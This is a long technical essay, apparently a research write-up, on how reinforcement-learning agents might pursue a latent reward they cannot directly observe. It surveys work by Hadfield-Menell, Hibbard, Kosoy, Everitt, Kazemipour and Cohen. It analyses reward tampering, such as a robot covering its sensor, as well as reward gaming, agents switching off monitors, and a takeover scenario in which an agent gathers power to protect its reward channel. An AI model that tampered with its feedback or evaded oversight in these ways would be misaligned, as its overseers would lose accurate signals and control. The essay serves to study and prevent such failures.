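|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

The inference works only if the robot knows the human's rule for choosing. The obvious rule, making whatever is worth most at the time, can lower the total reward. Under this rule, the human makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then about 4 higher, although the human's own items are worth 0.02 less.

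For any θ below 0.5, making staples gives a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and making one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51. The human does better with one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55), so in that range a sensible human departs from the rule that the robot used to interpret the human's choice.

The definition is incomplete because it assumes that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly on the best pair of policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the human to follow an agreed policy, and they leave to later work how the two would arrive at compatible policies. Someone also has to choose a parameter in the robot's likelihood. In their simulated navigation task, this parameter, λ, set how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Teaching worked best at intermediate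 values, because at λ = 0 the robot learned nothing from what it saw, and at very high values too many reward functions predicted the same path.

Solving the POMDP is also computationally demanding, because its single actor has to choose what the human would do for every possible θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, though the robot still needs some model of how the human's behaviour depends on θ.

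Everitt and colleagues call the general approach *direct learning*. The agent maximises R(Sₜ; θ\*), where θ\* is the intended parameter, and treats whatever the user provides, such as demonstrations, comparisons between outcomes or spoken instructions, as data Dₜ about θ\*. In theory, at least, the agent no longer tries to satisfy an implemented reward function. In the rocks and diamonds grid, a direct learning agent that knows the user's update to be trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds and collects them. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not change its estimate of θ\* in response.

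Both results depend on the designer specifying a prior P(θ\*) and a likelihood P(Dₜ₊₁ | θ\*, Sₜ, Aₜ). Everitt and colleagues point out that, within the model, the agent cannot learn this likelihood from data, because neither θ\* nor the resulting reward appears in the data. A common choice of likelihood is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. That may describe a user who is trying to get the task done, but it does not describe data that the agent has corrupted. Because the likelihood is conditioned on the agent's action, Aₜ, a designer could specify what corrupted data looks like, but only for kinds of corruption they had thought of in advance.

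### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually write down a reward function, and the agent maximises it as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She rewards speed and penalises grass. The robot later drives into lava, which she hadn't considered when she wrote the reward function.

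The reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w\* the weights that would express what she wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)]),

where φ(ξ) lists the features of a path, and the average is over the paths a robot would take in M̃ if it planned with w̃. Alice is thus more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment she was thinking about, and β says how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood into a probability for each possible w\*.

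Because M̃ contained no lava, two candidates for w\* that differ only in how they score lava explain Alice's choice equally well. The robot therefore keeps its prior belief about lava's score. It likewise remains uncertain about anything else the written reward was not meant to cover.

But uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. An agent that maximises expected reward acts on the mean, as in the office supplies example. If its prior is evenly balanced between lava being good and lava being bad, the mean is zero, and the robot takes the shortest route. To get the safe behaviour, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go beyond maximising expected latent reward by adding risk-averse planning, which steers the robot away from states whose reward is uncertain. With that addition, the robot avoided lava in their grid, even in versions where the designer had built no lava detector.

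The designer still has to supply a set of possible reward functions, a prior over them, a description of M̃ and a value for β. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because turning the likelihood into a proper probability means comparing w̃ with every other reward function Alice could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for example by letting the robot act as though it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃.

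### A reward defined on a learned model

All these definitions start from a model whose variables the designer has named. An agent that learns its own model will have variables that nobody has named, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes defining the reward on those. Hibbard was responding to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He starts with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are, and he judges this from a mental model built from his observations, rather than from the observations themselves.

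The agent computes its utility in two steps. From its history h of actions and observations, it picks the program that best explains what it has seen:

q₀ = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where the prior ρ(q) halves with every extra bit of program length. A program of this kind has internal states, and many sequences z of internal states may be compatible with the same history. The utility of the history is the average over them:

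u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

The designer cannot write u_q₀ in advance, because q₀ does not exist until the agent has learned it. Instead, the designer writes a *specification*, a description that an algorithm later matches to a structure in the learned model. The designer must also supply the class of programs, the prior, and a temporary utility function that motivates the agent to learn its model before it switches to the final utility function.

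Hibbard's first example has three true-or-false environment variables, s, r and v. The agent normally sees s and v but not r. It scores 1 whenever its action matches r, so its score is defined by a variable it does not observe. The agent can also overwrite what it sees with values of its choice, which gives it a small delusion box.

Each new value of r is the previous value of s, and s follows a fixed pattern except for a random change 1% of the time. An agent that keeps watching can therefore infer r. If it overwrites its observations, it gradually becomes less certain of r. This lowers its expected score, which is the probability it gives to the likelier value of r, so it leaves its observations alone. In a second example, the target is a variable the agent sees directly, and it has to predict the next value. It earns an average of 0.875 per step if it watches and 0.5 if it overwrites its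 observations. Hibbard notes that the incentive to keep watching comes from the randomness. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to watch.

Matching the specification was easy here because the learned model was tiny. Hibbard ran a program through 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values. Only the true rules, in two equivalent forms, reproduced the observed sequence, and the resulting model had exactly one unobserved variable. For the physical world, he imagines specifications such as John Smith's health, given through text, images and recordings, and he assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. If several things match, the definition doesn't determine which one to use. This is a large gap, because finding "health" inside a learned model is most of the difficulty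 in specifying what the agent should maximise.

The definition also relies on a single program. If two programs explain the history almost equally well, the agent uses the more likely one and ignores the other, even if they disagree about John Smith. The program it uses can change as evidence comes in. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), states that the utility must be a function of the entire history because the model is also a function of it. This raises the question of whether the target stays the same when the model changes.

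In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard responds to worries about accuracy by saying that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true of models that predict badly, but a model can predict every observation well and still contain nothing that corresponds to what the designer meant. An agent with such a model would have no accident to reveal the problem.

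### AIXI with a utility function over environments

In its standard form, AIXI adds up rewards that are part of its input. But it also considers every program that could be producing that input, so it seems a natural starting point for defining a reward on the world. It gives each program q that fits its history a weight of 2^(−length of q).

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U applied to the whole sequence of actions and perceptions. She wants the agent to pursue patterns in the environment instead of a number on a screen, but says that describing the patterns we value is the really hard question. She calls her approach strictly safer than specifying rewards, but also strictly harder, because the designer must know U in advance. The safety claim doesn't follow merely from using a utility function. As she observes, the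 sum of rewards is itself one possible U, so a designer could choose a U that is exactly as unsafe as the original.

A commenter on her post objected that the agent can only use sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. The agent's history also includes its actions, which helps. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some reward function on histories rewards only that policy. In their grid with fake diamonds, this function gives reward only if the agent steps up once, steps right once and stops, so the agent gains nothing from visiting the tile that adds fake diamonds. But anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly.

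A more radical variant applies the utility function to the program itself. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never sees, so the agent can choose actions to maximise

Σ_q 2^(−length of q) · U(q, a₁, a₂, …, aₘ),

summing over programs consistent with its history. Here the reward really is a function of the environment, and no input appears in it. The price is that U has to score every possible program. Programs do not come with labels for rooms or people, and two programs could compute the same world in completely different ways. Hibbard's agent has to find John Smith in one program, while this one has to find him in infinitely many. The formula leaves all of that to U.

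### The expected latent reward as a reward of its own

Whatever the construction, the agent can compute at every step how much latent reward it expects, given everything it has seen and done. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* calls this the *perceived effective reward*:

ER(h) = E[R\* | h],

where h is the history of actions and observations so far. The expected total of ER under any policy equals the expected total of R\*. To see why, take one time step and a policy π:

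E[ER(h)] = Σ_h P_π(h) · Σ_s P(s | h) · R(s) = Σ_s P_π(s) · R(s) = E[R\*].

The first equality is the definition. For the second, P_π(h) · P(s | h) is the joint probability of the history and the state, and summing over all histories gives the probability of the state. P(s | h) does not depend on π because the policy chooses actions from the history alone. The result holds at every step, so it also holds for a discounted sum. If the reward function is also unknown, s can include θ. Hibbard's u(h) has the same form, calculated with the single program q₀, and the result applies to it as long as q₀ stays the same.

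For the cleaning robot, the possible histories are:

| Action and reading | Probability, given the action | Observed reward | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, reads 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.973 |
| Clean, reads 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Cover, reads 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average ER from cleaning is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, which is the expected latent reward. Looking at the sensor can move the robot's belief up or down, but it does not raise the average.

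Everitt and colleagues describe Hibbard's idea more broadly, as a reward function that takes the agent's belief as its input. Such functions need not average out in this way. Suppose the reward were the square of the probability that the room is clean. After cleaning, the reward would be 0.64 if the robot never looked and about 0.73 on average if it did. The robot would have a reason to look even if it could do nothing with the information. ER avoids this because it is linear in the robot's belief.

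According to the post, replacing R\* with ER does not preserve *regret*, the gap between what an agent earns and what it would have earned had it known the true environment from the start. Under ER, the better-informed agent in this comparison still calculates its reward as if it did not know the environment. This matters for whether the agent can learn its reward, but not for which policy it should choose given its present beliefs. ER is also a more complicated function than R\*, and a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to maximise it.

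If ER is a function of the history, an ordinary reinforcement learner could use it as its reward, and the same policies would be best for that learner and the latent agent. In that sense, the latent agent is an observed-reward agent. But ER can depend on more than the sensor reading, because the history includes the robot's own action. The sensor reads 1 in two rows of the table, and ER is 0.973 in one and 0 in the other. A reward that depended only on the reading would be the same in both. Hibbard makes the same point about his agent and Ring and Orseau's. Their agents' utility depends only on observations, and if his agent's utility did too, the agent could not take account of having blocked its own view.

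The calculation has to use the action the robot actually took. If a programmer instead assumed that the robot had just cleaned, whatever it actually did, a reading of 1 would score 0.973 regardless of what produced it. Covering the sensor would then score 0.973 and cleaning would score 0.8 on average, so the robot would cover the sensor.

It also matters which model calculates ER. When the robot plans, it scores each possible future with its current probabilities. If it could overwrite its stored belief so that it became certain the room was clean, a later calculation of ER would return 1. But its current model predicts a dirty room and a false belief about it, so the robot scores the action 0. Suppose instead that a separate program computes ER and sends the result to a standard reinforcement learner. The learner maximises the number it will receive, and overwriting the belief would make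 that number 1. Although both designs use the same formula for ER, only the second robot has a reason to tamper with the program that computes it.

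## What an agent can learn about a reward it never sees

After a designer defines a latent reward, the agent still has to learn which actions produce it. The cleaning robot could do this because it knew in advance how often its sensor was wrong. An agent that starts with several hypotheses about its reward needs observations that favour some over others, and for some definitions of the reward no such observations exist.

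### Two hypotheses that no observation can separate

Vanessa Kosoy gives a minimal example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. The environment has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The agent has two actions, plus and minus. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent knows what each state is worth, but it makes the same observation whatever happens. It can switch actions at any step, so no mistake is permanent, but it never learns which hypothesis is true.

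Regret measures how much reward the agent loses through this ignorance. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. An agent that knew the environment would get 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, a total of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent averages 1/2 per step whatever it does, a total of 1/(2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 the totals are 9.5 and 5, so the regret is 4.5. As γ approaches 1 and the horizon lengthens, the average regret per step would shrink towards zero in a learnable problem, but here it approaches 1/2.

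If we replace the latent reward with the perceived effective reward, which is the agent's running estimate of it, the estimate is 1/2 at every step because the agent never learns anything. The agent's expected total is still 5, but the informed agent's total also falls to 5, because its reward is now the ignorant agent's estimate. The regret is therefore zero. Someone who analysed the problem this way would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn, even though an informed agent could earn almost twice as much latent reward.

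Kosoy attributes the problem to the good and bad states, which differ in reward but not in anything the agent could ever observe. The charity donor in Dominica could in principle check whether her money saved anyone. Kosoy contrasts this with caring about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same way whatever its condition, or even if it does not exist.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

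Her remedy is to attach rewards to what she calls *instrumental states* instead of to labels such as "good state". An instrumental state is defined by the probability of each sequence of observations the agent could make from it under each course of action. Two states with the same probabilities count as one and have the same reward, so the example above cannot arise.

An instrumental reward function gives each instrumental state a number, and it must be continuous and affine. Continuity means that differences the agent could detect only in the very distant future hardly affect the reward. Affine means that mixing states averages their rewards. For example, if no experiment could distinguish a state from a fair coin toss between a state worth 0 and a state worth 1, its reward has to be 0.5, because any other value would depend on something unobservable.

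Theorem 1 in the post connects these functions to experiments. For every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is a procedure that the agent can carry out, which ends with probability 1, and a way of scoring the results between −2 and 2. One run may give a poor estimate, but the average score equals the reward of the state in which the procedure began. Conversely, any procedure that ends with probability 1, together with a bounded score, defines an instrumental reward function.

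For the cleaning robot, the procedure could be to read the sensor once and use the corrected reading, (r − 0.1)/0.8, as the score. This score averages 1 in a clean room and 0 in a dirty one, which matches R\*.

But a covered sensor still scores 1.125, so a robot that learned this reward would cover the sensor. The designer would do better with a procedure that removes any cover before reading the sensor, which gives the covered, dirty room a reward of 0 (assuming the robot can always remove the cover). Kosoy's conditions make a reward learnable, but whether it is the reward the designer wanted depends partly on the experiment the designer chooses.

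An experiment can also spoil what it measures. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent that wants paperclips has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers control machinery that shapes scrap metal inside, where a few mice interfere with the work. The sounds from the box are only a rough guide to the result. The agent can open a shutter and look at the metal through a window, but this disrupts the machinery and ruins whatever has been made. The agent should open the shutter now and then to learn which lever movements work, but keep it closed most of the time, earning a reward it cannot see.

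Kosoy proves a regret bound for agents that see the whole state but do not know what it means for their reward, such as the robot that had to find out whether gold or silver is heavier. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most

C · ∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, and τ measures how much total reward can depend on where the agent starts. D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and C is a constant. The part that depends on γ falls from 0.19 at γ = 0.999 to 0.024 at γ = 0.999999. When the agent observes its reward, the corresponding bound has a square root in place of the cube root, and that part falls from 0.083 to 0.004. Judging by these upper bounds, an agent can still learn a hidden reward, but more slowly.

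The bound requires τ to be finite, which rules out traps, and the agent's own destruction is usually a trap. Kosoy describes a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by blocking bullets with its body. Every state after its destruction looks the same to the robot, so an instrumental reward function gives them all the same value, whether or not the client survives. She suggests that a human adviser might supply the missing values, but leaves the proof to future work.

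### When the signal may be wrong

Kosoy's agent can trust its experiments, at least on average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already examined what happens when the reward signal may be wrong and the agent does not know where.

They add a corruption function to an ordinary MDP. In state s the true reward is Ṙ(s), which is the latent reward in this setting, and the agent observes

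R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C_s might return the true reward unchanged in most states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. In another, a boat in a racing game scores points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. The definition therefore covers gaming the reward as well as tampering with it.

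Their first theorem concerns an agent for which every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. They measure a policy by its regret in the worst environment of this class, and show that

Reg(any policy) ≥ ½ · Reg(worst policy).

Every policy's worst-case regret over the class is at least half the largest regret possible. If a policy earns a total of G in any environment in the class, where the best possible total is G_max and the lowest is G_min, its regret is G_max − G. We can reverse that environment by replacing every true reward r with 1 − r and changing the corruption function so that the readings stay the same. The policy receives the same readings, so it behaves as before, but its regret is now G − G_min. The two regrets add up to G_max − G_min, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

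As far as the robot can tell, the reward from the shower may be false, and so may the reward from baking a cake. Its observations give it no more reason to doubt one than the other.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. They assume that the designers guarantee some states are free of corruption, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are plentiful. They compare an agent that maximises expected observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses the signal only as evidence. Even under these assumptions, for any q above 1 there is a class of environments in which both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

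The latent-reward agent fails because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. It ends up seeking whichever reading best indicates a high true reward according to its prior, and in an unlucky environment only a corrupt state provides that reading. This is a worst-case result, and an agent whose prior suits its environment could do far better. Still, it shows that treating reward as evidence is not a sufficient defence by itself.

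An agent that cannot tell good states from corrupt ones can still avoid staking everything on the highest reading. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the right threshold keeps its regret below about 0.06 per step under the same easy conditions. Everitt and colleagues also tested this on a small grid with several goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0:

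| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which chooses higher-valued actions more often | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising agent, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning and quantilising agents earned almost the same observed reward. The quantilising agent's true reward varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.32), as one would expect if it sometimes picked the corrupt tile. Quantilising works only if good states outnumber corrupt ones, which may not be true for a capable agent that can find many ways to corrupt its signal.

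### Feedback about other states

In these environments the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If a state corrupts the signal, no other reading contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot might ask a person whether it should stand in the shower.

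Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. The agent hears that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1:

| Type of feedback | Received in A | Received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Both states | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

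With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which the agent knows to be false. More generally, the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so the majority is right. Under these conditions, the latent-reward agent's average regret falls to zero.

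Whether real feedback meets the conditions depends on its type. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent could read them almost anywhere. A supervisor could evaluate the agent's behaviour after the agent has returned to a laboratory where the equipment is known to work. Inferring rewards from a person's actions is less secure, because an action mostly gives information about states the person can easily reach.

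Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such inference goes wrong. A robot can observe which of two states a person prefers only while it is in one of them, and there it always perceives the person choosing the same action. Either the person really is choosing that action, which means they prefer that state, or the robot is misperceiving a different action. Both explanations predict exactly the same observations. If the robot considers misperception less likely, it will stay in that state permanently, even if the person wanted the other one.

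The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the feedback is about. A broken camera fits this assumption, but a supervisor who is wrong about showers will give the same bad answer in every room, so taking the majority answer would not help.

Researchers at DeepMind built a version of decoupled feedback for trained agents in 2020. *REALab*, by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, is a simulated world in which the agent can change its feedback by pushing the objects that carry it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents on a supervisor's approval of individual actions. The supervisor judged an action drawn independently of the one the agent took. Ordinary reinforcement learners learned to tamper in this setting, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

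Separating the action a robot takes from the action it asks about can stop training from favouring tampering. Suppose a supervisor scores cleaning 1 and covering the sensor 0, but covering the sensor adds 2 to whatever score arrives. With ordinary feedback, cleaning gets 1 and covering gets 2, so training favours covering. Now suppose the robot takes each action half the time and, independently, asks about each action half the time. The extra 2 is added half the time whichever action the robot asks about, so cleaning averages 1 + 1 = 2, covering averages 0 + 1 = 1, and training favours cleaning. This relies on the tampering raising all scores equally. If covering raised only the scores for covering, by more than 2, training would favour covering again.

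### Rewards that stay hidden

A reward signal can also be accurate but sometimes missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards pass through a *monitor*, such as a person who is sometimes out of the room. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor either passes it on or shows nothing. Rewards the agent never sees still count towards its total. The agent's actions can affect what the monitor reveals, for example by switching on a sensor, but it may be penalised for this.

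If the agent can eventually observe every reward, it can learn the best policy. If some rewards are never observable, many environments that differ only in those rewards fit everything it could ever see. Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst of these environments, where every hidden reward has its lowest possible value. They call the best policy for that case *minimax-optimal*. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never see, either a snake or a treasure chest. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

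A pessimistic agent may never look for rewards it could have observed, because it expects the worst of every unseen reward. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which it seeks out rewards it has not yet observed and episodes in which it pursues reward on the pessimistic assumption. To decide how hard to keep looking, it puts an upper limit on the chance of observing a reward after n failed attempts. This limit is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 5, the limit falls from 0.39 after 10 attempts to 0.05 after 100.

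Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent is more than ε short of the minimax-optimal value on at most about

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the lowest probability of observing any reward that the monitor ever reveals. If that probability is 5% instead of 100%, the bound is 20 times larger.

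Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some squares whose reward the agent can never see. The agent loses 0.2 reward for each step the monitor is on. The algorithm learned to go to the treasure, avoid the hidden squares and switch the monitor off, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. An earlier method, Directed-E², kept visiting the hidden squares because it never corrected its random initial guesses about them, though they acknowledge that pessimistic initial guesses would eventually fix this. The new algorithm did better in 43 of 48 other test environments and about as well in the other five.

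The hidden squares were worth −10, so pessimism did well in the test. If they had contained treasure, the same policy would have missed it. Pessimism would not help in Kosoy's example, because both actions have the same worst case. More importantly for tampering, Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, so it can hide a reward but never falsify one. This assumption excludes a covered sensor that reads 1.

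### The message and what it refers to

So far, the agent has been unsure which states have high reward or how they affect the signal. It may also be unsure what kind of thing its reward is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

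In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and is always right. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or with a *proximal* model, in which it equals the number the camera reads. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

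The interview presents six assumptions behind the conclusion that this would end badly:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with a very strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent's actions offer some way to gain enough power to secure its reward.
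6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to run the experiment and adopt the proximal model. Assumptions 5 and 6 make this catastrophic. In an article in The Decoder, the same researchers point out that the agent could always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with humanity for every available joule.

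The experiment with the paper settles the question for the agent in this story because the agent maximises its observed reward. It is trying to predict the number it receives, and that number depends on the camera's input. The experiment would not settle the question for an agent with a latent reward. Suppose the cleaning robot is unsure whether R\* is the condition of the room or the sensor reading itself. Both hypotheses predict a reading of 1 if it covers the sensor, and they also predict the same readings after any other action. If the robot gives probability p to the reading being its goal, no reading will change p, because every reading is equally likely under both hypotheses.

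This resembles Kosoy's example, except that the robot could measure either of these two candidate rewards by experiment but can't measure which of them is its goal.

How much harm this does depends on p and on the cost of covering the sensor. In the original example, cleaning gives a clean room with probability 0.8 and a reading of 1 with probability 0.74. Let the robot also have the option of cleaning first and then covering the sensor, at an extra cost c. The expected latent rewards are:

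- Clean: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.74p = 0.8 − 0.06p
- Cover: p
- Clean, then cover: 0.8(1 − p) + p − c = 0.8 + 0.2p − c

Covering alone beats cleaning alone when p exceeds 0.8/1.06, or about 0.75. But cleaning and then covering beats cleaning alone whenever c is below 0.26p, because covering removes the 26% chance that the reading after cleaning is 0.

| p | Clean | Cover | Clean, then cover (before cost) | Worth adding the cover if c is below |
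|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.799 | 0.01 | 0.802 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

A robot that is 99% sure its goal is a clean room will therefore clean the room and, if it takes little enough effort, also cover the sensor. In a single step this does little damage, since the floor is clean. It would matter more if the robot needed the sensor later, or if guaranteeing the sensor's reading used up resources people need.

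A longer horizon also makes small values of p more important. Suppose the robot can permanently cover the sensor and still clean just as well. It then gains 0.26p on every later step. With p = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the total is 2.6, so the robot would give up more than two perfectly clean rooms to cover the sensor. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider short-sightedness as one remedy. Cohen says in the interview that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave in the way he fears, because experiments take up too much of the time it cares about. But a myopic agent is less useful for long-term tasks.

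The assumption about bias is the easiest to challenge, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some agents. For a chess program, the hypothesis that winning is rewarded is far simpler than the hypothesis that it is on a planet with a computer that could be made to record a win. For the cleaning robot, if covering carries a penalty of 0.001 and the robot acts once, p must be below about 0.0038, or odds of roughly 260 to 1 against. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of description, the reading must take about 8 bits more to describe than the clean room. That isn't many bits, but "the number from this sensor" is probably easier to specify than "a clean room", so the prior may well favour the reading.

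An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested showing the agent false numbers during training and marking them as errors. Cohen replied that the agent could add an exception to the proximal model, so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the error button. This makes the model more complicated, and Cohen would like to see research on whether enough such complications could make an agent ignore the proximal model. But the error markings still have to reach the agent through some physical signal, and the adapted model can always refer to that signal too.

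The interview also discusses Turner's argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training need not produce an agent that aims at reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to work out what counts as success while acting. It must therefore treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations whatever they are called. He describes an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as a reward maximiser with an enormous bias about where reward comes from. This answers Turner only for agents that keep learning their goal while they act. A system that has finished training and receives no further feedback might have fixed habits or aims. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use for some tasks, but that is a prediction about what people will want to build, not part of the proof.

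Cohen also stresses that the assumption of rational planning need not hold, since he has designed an agent that violates it. That agent considers many models of the world and judges each plan by its worst outcome under any model it finds plausible. If the cleaning robot similarly judged each option by the less favourable of the two hypotheses about R\*, cleaning would score 0.74 and covering the sensor without cleaning would score 0, however large p was. This pessimism about the goal would stop the robot from neglecting the room. But cleaning and then covering the sensor would score 0.8 − c, so the robot would still cover it if c were less than 0.06.

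### Why the likelihood has to come from the designer

The direct learning agent could not learn its likelihood from data, because the data never include the latent reward. The cleaning robot would have the same problem if nobody had told it how reliable its sensor is.

Suppose the robot has cleaned many times and has found that the sensor reads 1 on 74% of occasions. This fits the original account, in which cleaning usually works and the sensor is usually right. It fits equally well if cleaning produces R\* = 1 with probability only 0.2 and the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.1 when R\* = 1 and 0.9 when R\* = 0:

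0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

On the second account, the robot should avoid cleaning. More data would make the 74% figure more precise, but both accounts would still fit it. The robot can choose between them only if it already has some information about how R\* relates to the readings, which the likelihood provides.

Extra sensors do not remove the need for prior assumptions. A second camera could show that the first is faulty, but only if the robot already assumes that both cameras are meant to track the same thing and seldom fail together. The bound of q corrupt states and the truthfulness of the monitor are assumptions of this sort. In Kosoy's setting, the designer must choose the experiment whose average score counts as the reward.

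A designer can also set p to zero by defining R\* as the condition of the room and giving the robot no other hypothesis. The robot then has no reason to cover the sensor to change the reading. But if the designer's description of a clean room is wrong, the robot cannot use its readings to correct it, because it has no alternative hypothesis.

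## What intervening on a latent reward could mean

A cleaning robot that maximises R\* has no reason to cover its sensor, but it might have other ways to interfere with its reward. To list them, we can write the latent reward as

R\* = f(S; θ),

where S is the state of the world, θ is the reward parameter and f is the rule that combines them. For the robot, S is the condition of the room. So far, R\* has depended only on whether the room was clean. Now let θ stand for what the room's owner, who is the principal, wants. She may want the room clean, or she may want the robot to leave it alone because the papers on the floor are in a particular order. R\* is 1 if the room is in the condition she wants and 0 if it isn't. At the start the room is dirty and she wants it clean, so R\* is 0.

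"Intervening on the latent reward" could then mean any of five acts. In the table, harm is judged by what the owner wanted before the robot acted.

| Act | What the robot would do | Does R\* change? | Does a robot that maximises R\* gain? | Does the act harm the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the state S | Clean the room | Yes, from 0 to 1 with probability 0.8 | Yes, 0.8 on average | No |
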